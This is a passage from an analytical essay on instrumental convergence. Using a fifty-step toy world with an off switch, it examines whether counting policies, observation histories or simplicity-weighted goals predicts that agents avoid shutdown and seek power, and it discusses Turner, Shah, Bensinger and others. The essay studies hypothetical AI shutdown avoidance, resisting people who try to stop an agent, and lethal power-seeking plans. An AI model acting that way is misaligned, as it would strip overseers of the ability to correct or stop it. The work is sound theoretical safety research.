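Equal weights are usually justified by the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to distinguish get equal probability. Suppose two observers have the same information, but one applies the rule to the policies the agent might follow and the other applies it to the observation histories that might occur. The first should be 99.5 per cent sure that the agent will shut itself down, and the second 89 per cent sure that it won't. The principle doesn't determine who is right, because it can be applied only after someone has supplied the list of possibilities.

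Counting effects also requires deciding which effects are different enough to count separately. That is much like deciding what goals can be about, a choice that counting policies was supposed to avoid. If we care only whether the agent's power light is on at the end, there are two possible effects, and the share in which the agent survives is a half. The share would drop back to 0.5 per cent if the screen kept showing a dead agent's commands, as in the earlier variation on Turner's pixel world.

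### A chooser with no goal

The count of observation histories can also determine how an agent acts. The agent has no preference among histories. At each step, it picks one of the histories still open to it, all with equal probability, and takes the first action towards it.

With one step left, ten histories are open to it, one of which is "off", so it switches itself off with probability 1/10. With two steps left, each of the nine numerals leads on to ten histories, and switching off leads to one:

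9 × 10 + 1 = 91.

With two steps left, the probability of switching off at the next step is 1/91. With three steps left, there are 9 × 91 + 1 = 820 histories, and the probability is 1/820. At the start of the run, it is about one in 5.8 × 10⁴⁷. An agent that chose evenly among actions would switch itself off with probability 1/10 at every step.

Over the whole run, this chooser survives 8/9 of the time, and about eight in nine of its shutdowns happen at the last step. Its avoidance of the off switch comes entirely from the number of histories behind each action, though an observer who saw it avoid the switch for 49 steps and then do so a little less reliably might well conclude that it wanted to stay alive.

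### Random walks that count paths

Physicists have studied the same contrast between counting steps and counting paths. An ordinary random walker on a network moves to each neighbouring point with equal probability. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) instead made all paths of the same length between the same two endpoints equally likely. Their walk has maximal entropy, which means it spreads probability over paths as evenly as the network allows.

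In the formula for this walk, the probability of moving from point i to a neighbouring point j is

ψⱼ / (λψᵢ).

The number ψ attached to each point reflects how many long paths run through it, and λ is the factor by which the number of paths grows with each step. (In linear algebra, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, and the ψ values form the corresponding eigenvector.) In a row of four rooms, an ordinary walker in the second room moves to the first, a dead end, half the time. The path-counting walker does so only 38 per cent of the time, because more long paths continue through the third room.

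The two walks are identical on a network where every point has the same number of links, but small irregularities can make them very different. Burda and colleagues removed a small fraction of the links from a square grid. An ordinary walker visits a point with three links three quarters as often as a point with all four. In a large enough grid, the path-counting walker spends almost all its time in the largest roughly circular region with no missing links.

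Our example world resembles the regular network if we count action-observation histories. Every situation has ten continuations, even after shutdown, so an agent that counted these paths would choose its actions uniformly at random. If we count observation histories instead, shutdown makes the network irregular. The comparison with physics is only an analogy, because Burda and colleagues required links that run in both directions and shutdown is irreversible.

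In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer argued that intelligent-looking behaviour arises in systems that move towards states with more possible futures. They called the push towards such states a causal entropic force. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, applied the idea to groups of people and animals. In their simplest example, one door leads to four final options and another leads to one. If all five are equally likely, an agent goes through the first door with probability 4/5.

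Nobody in the example knows which door has more behind it, but under the assumption, agents still tend to choose the same door. If eight agents each toss a coin, they all end up behind the same door 0.8 per cent of the time. If we assign them at random to the final options and average over the two possible positions of the better door, the formula in Mann and Garnett gives about 17 per cent. They present the equal probabilities as expressing maximum ignorance about the agents' long-term plans. But someone equally ignorant about which door each agent prefers would have predicted the coin-toss result. Assuming that all futures are equally likely is a substantial claim about how agents behave, and it needs its own evidence.

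Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that Wissner-Gross and Freer's force should often be zero. If time moves in steps and random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. The total for a whole path is then the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. Kappen allowed for exceptions, including walls that absorb whatever hits them, though the walls would then cause all of the behaviour. The walls in the original examples were elastic, so things bounced off them. The off switch in our world acts as an absorbing wall. Without it, all the actions would lead to equally many histories, and the goal-free chooser would not favour any of them.

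### Agents that seek variety

Other researchers have built agents to pursue varied futures. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent gets no external reward and tries to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible. Death offers no variety because the only action left is "stay", so the framework, they write, "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

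They tested this in a simulated building with four rooms and a small food source in each. Each agent had an energy store that fell by one unit per step. An agent following the principle filled its store, wandered through all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed near one food source. A third agent, which chose among its available actions with equal probability, died before it had seen much of the building. The third agent is the closest of the three to a policy drawn with equal weights, and its poor performance is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic.

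In the fifty-step world, the maximum occupancy principle leads to exactly the goal-free chooser described above, provided that the agent cares only about variety in its actions, doesn't discount later steps and has a single available action once it is off. Write Z(m) for the exponential of the value of being on with m steps left. The formula that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive for the best policy then becomes

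Z(m) = 9 × Z(m − 1) + 1, with Z(0) = 1,

and the agent switches itself off with probability 1/Z(m). The first three values of Z are 10, 91 and 820. Their own agents do discount the future, which changes the numbers but leaves the aversion to dead ends in place.

An agent that explicitly aims to keep its future varied can behave exactly like one that picks among histories at random.

The result depends on what a switched-off agent can do. If it still had ten commands available, as it does under the rules of the example world, its actions could vary as much as a live agent's. Z(m) would be 10ᵐ in both cases, and a live agent would switch itself off with probability 1/10 at each step. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), which extends the principle to agents that can't see everything around them, also rules this out by definition. When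 an agent in the paper's grid runs out of energy, "stay" becomes its only action, and the value of that state is set to zero.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues identify another assumption that matters. They considered measuring the variety of an agent's actions relative to a default policy that chooses evenly among the available actions. Under this measure, having more actions is no advantage, because the measure subtracts the most the agent could gain by using all of them. If variety in actions is all that counts, the agent does best by copying the default. In the example world it would then choose evenly among its ten actions while on and survive with probability 0.9⁵⁰. The agent therefore favors survival when we count the available paths but not when we compare its actions with random ones, which is much the same difference we found between counting histories and counting policies.

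*Empowerment* avoids the problem of idle commands in a different way. It measures how much an agent's actions influence what it observes later, so commands that have no effect don't increase it. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Our agent has an empowerment of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while it is on. Once it is off, its empowerment is zero bits, even though it can still issue ten commands.

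But influence over an observation isn't worth much if the observation doesn't matter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which permanently turns off a display, or keep the display and use buttons to change its digits. An agent rewarded for empowerment always keeps the display. It still observes the alarm if it rings, but while the alarm is silent, the agent can't tell whether it will ever ring. The example was written for exploration, but it applies equally to counts of effects. The numerals in the fifty-step world are also just digits on a display, and survival accounts for 8/9 of the observation histories only because we chose to treat every series of digits as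 a different outcome.

### Goals that look only at some features

If policies that survive are so rare, why would anything select them? One answer appeared in the forum discussion of Turner's pixel argument. A participant suggested splitting a utility function over policies into two parts:

u(π) = r(f(π)).

The function f extracts the features of the world that the goal is about, and r rates those features. For a state-based goal, f might give the states that the policy visits and how often it visits them. The participant suggested that the vast majority of policies lead to much the same features, while a few power-seeking policies can lead to a far greater range. If so, for most choices of r, only those few policies could produce the highest-rated features.

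The fifty-step world fits this description. If f is the final observation, it is "off" for 99.5 per cent of policies, and the remaining 0.5 per cent are spread over the nine numerals. If r gives each of the ten observations an independent random number, a numeral gets the highest number nine times in ten, and every policy that ends on that numeral belongs to the 0.5 per cent. If f is the whole observation history, the same 0.5 per cent of policies produce 8/9 of the possible histories, so a random r selects from them 8/9 of the time. A very small fraction of all policies can therefore include most of the policies that random goals select.

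The participant was unsure how to turn this into a general argument. One difficulty was that the argument works only if f loses a lot of information. If we model policies and features as lists of numbers of equal length, and f as a randomly chosen linear map from one to the other, then f almost certainly loses nothing. Each policy has its own features, so no small group of policies covers a disproportionate share of them. Goals can also be about the policy itself, such as maximizing one particular number inside a neural network, and an f for that goal need not have anything to do with staying on. The participant replied that in practice most changes to a policy have effects that scatter and cancel out, so the features people care about barely change. That seems plausible for a robot that twitches, but it is an observation about the physical world that counting policies can't establish.

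A second version divided the policy into two components. In our world, these could be the first instruction and all the later ones. The later instructions can greatly change what the agent sees, unless the first is action 0, in which case they have no effect. The participant thought an argument like Turner's might show that random goals avoid settings of the first component that make the second useless. But if nearly all policies do nearly nothing, the few remaining ones must cover the whole range of features. The participant suspected that this would require the two components to interact in very complicated ways, which might make good policies hard to find by any search. The participant later wrote that the argument didn't work, at least as it stood.

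We don't need the general argument in the example world, because we put a one-way switch into the rules and can count what lies on either side of it. For other worlds, someone would have to show that f has the required shape. The discussion started from a hunch that instrumental convergence should hold for goals over policies that get powerful behaviour out of simple rules. One reply was that a tendency towards powerful behaviour is nearly the same as instrumental convergence, so assuming that tendency does little to explain the convergence.

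## Counting simpler policies more heavily

An equal count gives nearly all its weight to policies that nobody could build. In the fifty-step world, an unrestricted policy must specify an action for each of about 6.4 × 10⁴⁶ situations in which the agent is still on. A typical policy has no pattern, so storing it requires a lookup table with one entry per situation. With ten possible actions, each entry takes about 3.3 bits, and the whole table takes about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits. At one atom per bit, that would use up roughly a tenth of the Moon. Turner's world of 10,000 pixels has about 10¹⁹⁶ situations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

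The co-author of Leike and colleagues who corrected Shah's construction made this objection in a comment on Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the post with the twitching robot. The commenter accepted Shah's conclusion but argued that effectively random policies are probably physically impossible to implement, because their tables would be larger than the universe. The AI systems that people build are far from that extreme, and the commenter suspected that, because of physical limits, general intelligence requires some pursuit of goals.

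Shah replied that you could still have the randomly twitching robot. A robot that rolls dice to choose its actions doesn't need a table. In a deterministic world, it could instead follow a fixed script of random-looking actions. A script that lists fifty actions and carries them out whatever the screen shows takes only 166 bits, and a randomly chosen script survives exactly as often as a randomly chosen policy, 0.5 per cent of the time. So the objection rules out the enormous tables but not the behaviour they produce.

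### Weighting by program length

Instead of excluding complicated policies, we can give them less weight. *Simplicity weighting* gives an object described by a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. One way to understand the formula is to imagine tossing a coin to write a computer program, one bit per toss. Any particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, and each extra bit halves the chance. A policy's weight is the combined weight of all the programs that carry it out, and the shortest of them usually contributes most. (For the weights to add up to no more than one, no program may be the opening part of another.)

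In a discussion with Turner, a forum commenter who posts as Ofer suggested that a definition of instrumental convergence should weight each reward function by the probability that we will encounter an AI pursuing it. Ofer took this to mean giving simpler reward functions more weight. It is a further assumption that AI systems will follow such a distribution, although there is some evidence that training neural networks favours simple functions.

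The weights also depend on the programming language. We can translate any program from one language to another by adding an interpreter, so the shortest programs for the same policy differ in length by at most the size of an interpreter. That difference hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it can matter more than anything else for short programs, because an interpreter of 200 bits allows weights to differ by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

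### Tables, planners and constant policies

Now consider programs that read their actions from a table. Each consists of r bits of code for reading the table, followed by N bits for the table itself. One such program has a weight of 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺ᴺ⁾, which is practically zero when N is 2 × 10⁴⁷. But there are 2ᴺ possible tables, and together they have a weight of

2ᴺ × 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺ᴺ⁾ = 2⁻ʳ.

Simplicity weighting makes each random-looking policy extremely unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined share stays the same whatever the size of the table. The same calculation works for 166-bit scripts.

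A planner needs code that models the world, works out what each course of action would lead to and picks the best. Suppose this code takes p bits and is followed by a description of the goal. If the weights of all the goal descriptions add up to one, the planners have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵖ. Looking up an entry in a table surely takes less code than simulating a world, so p should be larger than r, and the tables should outweigh the planners.

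Both take more code than policies that do the same thing all the time. Shah's post mentions an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The equivalent policy in the fifty-step world takes the same numbered action at every step, so it needs a little code for repetition and the action's number. The lengths in this table are invented for illustration.

| Kind of program | Bits of shared code | Combined weight | Share that stays on for all 50 steps |
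|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | 90% |
| Reads actions from a table or script | 50 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.5% |
| Plans towards a random goal about the final observation | 500 | 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 90% |

With these lengths, the programs that repeat one action have about a billion times the weight of the tables, which have about 10¹³⁵ times the weight of the planners. Nearly all the weight is therefore on policies that repeat one action, and nine out of ten of those stay on. A policy that always takes action 7 even avoids the off switch in every situation, which was practically impossible under equal weights.

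Survival is common here because a simple program contains few separate choices. A policy that alternates between two randomly chosen actions has only two chances to include action 0, so it survives 81 per cent of the time. But avoiding action 7 is just as common as avoiding action 0 if all ten numbers take the same number of bits to write. Zero may take fewer, since it is the default value in many programming languages. If writing 0 takes one bit and the other nine numbers share the remaining half of the weight, then half of the constant policies, by weight, switch the agent off at the first step.

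To test whether an agent stays on because of what the switch does, we could move the switch from action 0 to action 7 and tell every agent about the change. The policy that always takes action 7 now shuts down immediately. A planner with the new rules in its model avoids action 7 and takes action 0 freely. People who worry about power-seeking are worried about agents like the planner, but planners have less than 10⁻¹⁴⁴ of the total weight in the illustration.

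Program length also doesn't reflect running time. A short planner that tries all 10⁵⁰ sequences of actions counts as simple, though no computer could finish the search. The *speed prior*, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, also takes running time into account, so it would greatly reduce the weight of such a planner but barely reduce that of a script.

Weighting by simplicity does favour planners over large tables that behave the same way. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that once a table has enough entries, it takes a longer program than computing the function directly, even if the entries are encoded as efficiently as possible. So if we already know that a system behaves like a planner in a vast number of situations, it is far more likely to contain planning code than a table that happens to match. But most of the tables in the sum don't match any planner,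 and they keep their weight unless we have some reason to exclude them.

### Whether simple goals favour survival

We could instead give simpler goals more weight and assume that the agent is good at pursuing whatever goal it has. The weighting then doesn't depend on the complexity of the planning code. Shah expected an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

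A reader of Turner's pixel argument asked whether its results would hold under such a weighting. Shah replied that the numbers would change but the conclusion would probably be similar. By the theorems, every reward function that doesn't favour power has some number N of rearranged versions that do. We can describe one of those versions by taking the program for the original function and adding instructions for the rearrangement. Shah thought these instructions would add only a small, constant number of bits, in which case the N versions could together outweigh the original.

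Ofer objected that the instructions also have to identify one version out of N. If the instructions take n bits, each version has only 2⁻ⁿ of the original's weight, so the N versions outweigh the original only if n is less than log₂ N, which is too few bits to tell N versions apart. In the pixel world, N is about 10¹⁹⁶, and identifying one version takes about 651 bits. Multiplying 10¹⁹⁶ by 2⁻⁶⁵¹ gives roughly one, so the extra bits cancel the advantage in numbers.

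Shah conceded this and added the missing bits. Under the revised argument, power-seeking could be a little less probable than its opposite, though Shah didn't expect the true gap to be that large. Ofer replied that the "small constant" wasn't small, because a program that searches for suitable rearrangements has to contain a representation of the whole environment and a way to check each candidate. Ofer estimated that this takes far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. The power-seeking versions could then have less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁻³⁰) of the original's weight.

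Shah retracted the claim but still thought that similar, weaker results probably hold in practice. The retraction doesn't show that simple goals disfavour power. As Ofer noted, the power-seeking functions may well have more weight than this way of constructing them reveals, because some will have much shorter descriptions. For example, "Finish on a 7" is easy to describe without first describing a goal of being switched off and then rearranging it.

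A small example suggests how giving simpler goals more weight could change the majority for goals over observation histories. Suppose each goal ranks one history in the fifty-step world as the best. Half the weight goes to goals of seeing the same thing at every step, shared equally among the nine numerals and "off", and the other half is spread evenly over all histories. The goal of seeing "off" throughout then has a twentieth of the weight, so 95 per cent of the weight favours surviving the first step. Under equal weights, all but one in 5.8 × 10⁴⁷ of these goals favour surviving it. There is still a majority under the new weights, but its size depends on which descriptions are chosen to be short.

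Turner gave a separate argument for goals over action-observation histories, where the original finding was that no opening action has an advantage. A utility function can give 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain step after a certain history, and 0 otherwise. Such a function has a reasonably short program, and we can write one for any action at any step. Turner concluded that simplicity weighting would change the numbers for these goals but not the general pattern, even though functions about later steps probably need longer programs.

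This is fairly convincing for the first step of our example. "Take action 0 first" and "take action 7 first" have descriptions of about the same length, so a tenth of the weight on goals like these goes to shutting down. At the fiftieth step, the program may have to list 49 earlier actions, which takes up to 163 bits. A more serious difficulty is that some functions over action-observation histories ignore actions, such as "finish on a 7", and many of these are simple too. If they have most of the weight, a majority could again favor survival. In another forum discussion, a participant guessed that power-seeking functions might have most of the measure under a simplicity weighting over all computable utility functions. No one has proved this either way, and as the example with "off" shows, the answer can depend on the language.

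### Compression as a test for goals

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) used simplicity instead to decide which systems have goals. Fernandez accepted Shah's point about the twitching robot, but proposed that a system is goal-directed only if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it.

This can mean either saving effort or compression. To save effort, someone playing against a chess program could ask what move they would make if they were trying to win, which would usually work better than going through its source code by hand. For compression, we could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with one that models the whole world and picks the behaviour that scores best under a utility function tailored to the twitching. Fernandez argued that the second program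 would be longer and predict no better. A complicated pattern of twitches would make the first program longer too, but that program should remain the shorter of the two as long as the twitching doesn't seem aimed at anything.

This test is hard to pass in the fifty-step world. A plain list of the actions in one run takes 166 bits, so if planning code takes 500 bits, no goal can give the shortest description of a single run, however purposeful the run looks. To make up for the planning code, a goal has to save more than 500 bits in describing the agent's actions, which requires at least 150 actions that we couldn't otherwise predict. We would therefore need to know much of the agent's policy, such as how it responds when someone forces it to take an unexpected action, and not just its behaviour in one run.

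Fernandez expected most systems that pass the test to seek computing power and protect their survival. If we know a system's utility function better than we know its habits, we can often predict it best by imagining what we would do with the same goal. For most goals, we would want computing power and survival.

Shah thought that this argument proved too much. Many people without technical training, including some of Shah's relatives, understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. "It has a goal" may be our best model of a system only because we know so little about the system, and in that case we have no good reason to trust the model in extreme situations. We would have more reason to trust it if it made very accurate predictions in situations that nobody had seen before.

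The laptop is a problem for the test based on effort, because the effort depends on what the observer knows. It is less of a problem for the test based on compression, because the length of the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on how much its owner knows about computers. A reply to Shah defended the proposal differently, arguing that the definition should also count mice as agents, even though mice aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with how powerful an optimiser the system is according to the best model of it.

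Another commenter liked the definition but doubted that it would help with a proposed AI design. To find out whether a utility function best describes the system, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with many possible maximisers. By then we could probably just check whether the system deceives people or seeks power.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), also recommended by the co-author who raised the lookup-table objection, turns a comparison of this kind into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain the same system by its mechanism or by its beliefs and desires. A *device* is a direct rule from past inputs and outputs to the next output, or in other words a policy. An *agent* is a goal together with the behaviour that serves it. A thermostat is a borderline case,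 because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

Orseau and colleagues put one distribution on devices and another on goals, and give the two explanations equal prior probability. Let D be the average probability that the devices give to the observed actions, weighted by the first distribution, and let G be the same average for the agents. By Bayes' rule,

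probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D).

In the general version, a device described by n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, and goals can have weights of the same kind. The agents can also make mistakes. Each takes one of the best actions for its goal most of the time and some other action at an error rate that can be small or large, and the calculation averages over the possible rates.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. They gave the four goals equal weight and used a uniform distribution over the devices' probabilities of moving each way, instead of using program lengths.

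| Movement | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

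The slow trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence for a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions were unlikely to lead there. On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the evidence strongly favoured the device explanation. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, it favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin.

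Neither the devices nor the agents were a good explanation of random movement. Guessing that each move was equally likely to be up, down, left or right would have given the observed moves a higher probability than either did. Such movement is typical of most policies when each policy counts equally, and the calculation rightly gives little evidence of a goal in it.

But the equal prior probability gives agents a large advantage. In the earlier sum, planners needed p bits for their planning code and their model of the world, but here those bits aren't counted against the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices include every possible program, some of those programs can interpret any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter. The evidence for an agent over a device then has an upper limit, however long we watch. They suggest using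 the speed prior to weaken this limit, because it would also penalize planning devices for the time their planning takes.

This creates the opposite problem. If every device also counts as an agent with some goal, as Shah's construction allows, and the weighting penalizes only devices for computation, then everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of n bits a weight of 2⁻²ⁿ instead of 2⁻ⁿ. They offer the factor of two in the exponent only as an example, and a different factor would change how some systems are classified.

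## Counting only policies that succeed at a task

Companies build AI systems to perform tasks and discard the ones that fail, so we may learn little about the systems they keep by counting all policies, nearly all of which are useless. An obvious fix is to pick a task, discard every policy that fails at it and ask how many of the rest seek power. We still need a measure over policies, because discarding the failures doesn't change the relative weights of the policies that succeed.

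### How much survival a task requires

Suppose all policies in the fifty-step world have equal weight and the task is to see a 7 at step 50. A policy succeeds if it avoids action 0 for 49 steps and then takes action 7. About one policy in 1,750 does this. Every successful policy therefore stays on for the whole run, compared with 0.5 per cent of all policies.

If the 7 has to appear at step 5 instead, 6.6 per cent of policies succeed. Success guarantees safe instructions for the first five steps but leaves the other 45 as random as before, so the share of successful policies that stay on to the end is

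0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.0087,

or about 0.9 per cent.

| Task | Policies that succeed | Successful policies that stay on for all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| See a 7 at step 5 | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| See a 7 at step 25 | 0.8% | 7% |
| See every numeral at least once | 10% | 5% |
| See a 7 at step 50 | 0.06% | 100% |
| See "off" at step 50 | 99.5% | 0% |

The third task has no fixed deadline. An agent sees all nine numerals only if 0 is the last of the ten numbers to come up, which happens almost exactly a tenth of the time. Most of these agents then switch themselves off before the run ends, since the task gives them no reason to continue.

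Restricting the count to successful policies therefore adds only as much survival as the task requires. It also adds little robustness. If someone forces each policy that ends on a 7 at step 50 to take a different harmless action once, its instructions for the 9,800 situations that could follow are still random, so practically none of these policies has safe instructions for all of them.

We can get more robust policies by making the task harder. Suppose a policy succeeds only if it still ends on a 7 after any one forced action in the first 49 steps. Every successful policy then has safe instructions in all 9,800 situations, because otherwise it would sometimes end on "off". Useful systems usually have to cope with disturbances, so the harder task may be more realistic. If the disturbances include people trying to stop the agent, every successful policy resists them when success means finishing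 anyway, but none does when success includes stopping when asked.

### Random plans for very ambitious goals

Some people who worry about AI think that the most ambitious tasks are like seeing a 7 at step 50, because hardly any plan could succeed at them without seeking power. Rob Bensinger made this argument in 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

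A plan here is a sequence of actions, which may include thoughts and text, so it resembles a fixed script more than a policy. Bensinger gives three reasons for expecting a plan that achieves brain emulation to be lethal. First, brain emulation is so hard that a successful plan usually has to involve acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats. Third, human bodies and the food, water and air that people need are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", whatever the planner wants. On this view, the vast majority of successful plans, though not all, would be unsafe.

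The first reason shows only that successful plans would have dangerous abilities. The conclusion that everyone would die also depends on the other two reasons, especially the premise that plans which leave people alone seldom succeed. In the fifty-step world, a policy that shows a 7 at step 5 has to stay on until then, but most such policies don't use their position to stay on any longer.

How much the argument relies on the premise depends on how plans are weighted. Bensinger gives no formula, but one reader who replied to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* took "weighted by length" to mean a simplicity weighting. Another couldn't see why lethal plans would dominate the successful plans under such a weighting. If we don't know exactly how the world will respond to a plan, learning that it succeeds multiplies its weight by its probability of success. Suppose a safe plan would work half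 the time and a version that first seizes the world's resources would work 99 per cent of the time. Counting only successful plans then favours the second by a factor of about two. That advantage disappears if the extra steps take even one more bit to write down.

If the safe plan would work only once in a million attempts, the lethal version could be about 20 bits longer and still have as much weight. Lethal plans could also dominate if there are far more of them, for example because a plan that controls everything still works after many small changes to its details. So the argument works only if safe plans are very unlikely to succeed, or lethal ones are short or plentiful. Bensinger gives reasons to expect something like this but doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

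Applying the argument to AI requires a further premise. Bensinger separately claims that current methods are on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems, but argues that people are used to plans that are either weak or made by human brains, and that AI systems will eventually produce plans that are neither.

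The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that human plans don't look like randomly sampled ones either. Evolution was a search process that produced brains, and brains search for plans. If such searches tended to produce random-looking plans, people's plans should look random too. Pope also pointed out that we can describe any process for generating plans as random sampling under some prior. Anyone using the argument to predict disaster has to specify which prior AI systems follow and how it differs from the human one.

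Another reader suggested that instead of asking an AI to achieve a goal, we could ask it to predict how a person would try to achieve it, and then follow the prediction. The predicted plans are a very different set from all the plans that would work, so someone would need a separate argument that the predicted plans tend to be dangerous.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI risk, objected to leaving out goals. Bensinger had called it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents", but agents that try to achieve goals were exactly what worried Ngo. A reply defended Bensinger's emphasis by arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of problems. This is much the same disagreement as the one over whether to count goals or policies.

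### Whether the space of plans is to blame

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner calls Bensinger's idea *success-conditioned convergence*. "Most" refers to goals in ordinary instrumental convergence, but in Bensinger's argument it refers to plans that achieve one hard goal. Turner objects that any such claim depends on how an AI selects its plans. For example, suppose a long hallway has a one-way door to a room of apples at one end and a one-way door to a room of bananas at the other. The layout prevents anyone with only a few minutes from eating both fruits, whatever they want, but it doesn't determine which door they take.

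Turner measures the world's contribution to the danger by the *alignment tax*, which is how much less likely an AI is to succeed if it considers only safe plans. If no safe plan works, the tax is at its maximum and the danger comes from attempting the task. If safe plans are easy to find, there is hardly any tax, and any danger comes from how the AI chooses. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the AI, specifically on whether it would give up some chance of success to stay safe.

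This is the best reply to the random-plan argument, though it doesn't show that the argument's conclusion is false. A commenter defended Bensinger's approach with an analogy from physics. An open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. Nearly all arrangements of the particles put close to half in each container, so anyone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55 per cent on one side. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. Still, the number of arrangements is a good first explanation of why an ordinary person would fail. The commenter suggested that "most programs that lead to brain emulation kill everyone" might explain the failure of real projects in the same way. The commenter took no firm position, but thought Turner needed more than the possibility of a safer distribution to rule this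 out.

Turner answered that, whatever is true of programs, it is wrong to blame the space of programs *instead of* how we sample from it. The commenter partly agreed, but thought people could still reasonably blame the space while leaving unstated their assumption of equal or length-based weights.

The gas example works because nearly every way of closing a door ignores where the particles are, so almost any realistic method gives the same result. Similarly, when the task is to see a 7 at step 50, the weights make no difference because every successful policy stays on. They matter enormously when the task is to see a 7 at step 5. With equal weights, 0.9 per cent of successful policies last to the end. If nearly all the weight is on policies that repeat one action, as in the earlier illustration of simplicity weighting, nearly all the successful ones take action 7 at every step and never shut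 down. Bensinger's argument can do without a theory of how AI systems choose plans only if brain emulation resembles the step-50 task, which would mean that the alignment tax is close to its maximum.

### Satisficers

An agent that chose at random among successful options would be a *satisficer*. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for people who look for a good enough option instead of the best one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses with equal probability among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold it has set.

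Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives and ends the game with a cherry or an apple. The utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. In two of the six orders, death has utility 0, so only the fruits are good enough and Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are good enough, so Pac-Man survives half the time. The average survival rate over all six orders is two thirds, the same as for an agent that always picks the best outcome.

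The two agents reach that average differently. The maximiser survives in four of the six orders and dies in the other two. The satisficer strictly favours survival in two orders and favours neither outcome in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli's caption describes two thirds of the orders as strictly favouring survival, which is true of the maximiser but not of the satisficer.

A satisficer's options are different outcomes or gambles over outcomes, and two policies that lead to the same outcome count as one option. In the fifty-step world, if the agent considers any outcome good enough when it sees a 7 at step 5, and it chooses with equal probability among the policies that achieve this, it stays on to the end 0.9 per cent of the time. If it instead chooses with equal probability among the observation histories that have a 7 in fifth place, it stays on 89 per cent of the time, because there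 are 9⁴⁹ such histories in which it never shuts down and only about an eighth as many in which it does. An agent that picks at random among good-enough options may therefore shut down nearly always or seldom, depending on whether it picks among policies or histories.

### The definition of retargetability

Satisficers are one example of the *retargetable* decision-makers mentioned earlier, whose choices we can change by changing a setting. The setting is usually a utility function, but it can be anything we can permute. In one example, it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.

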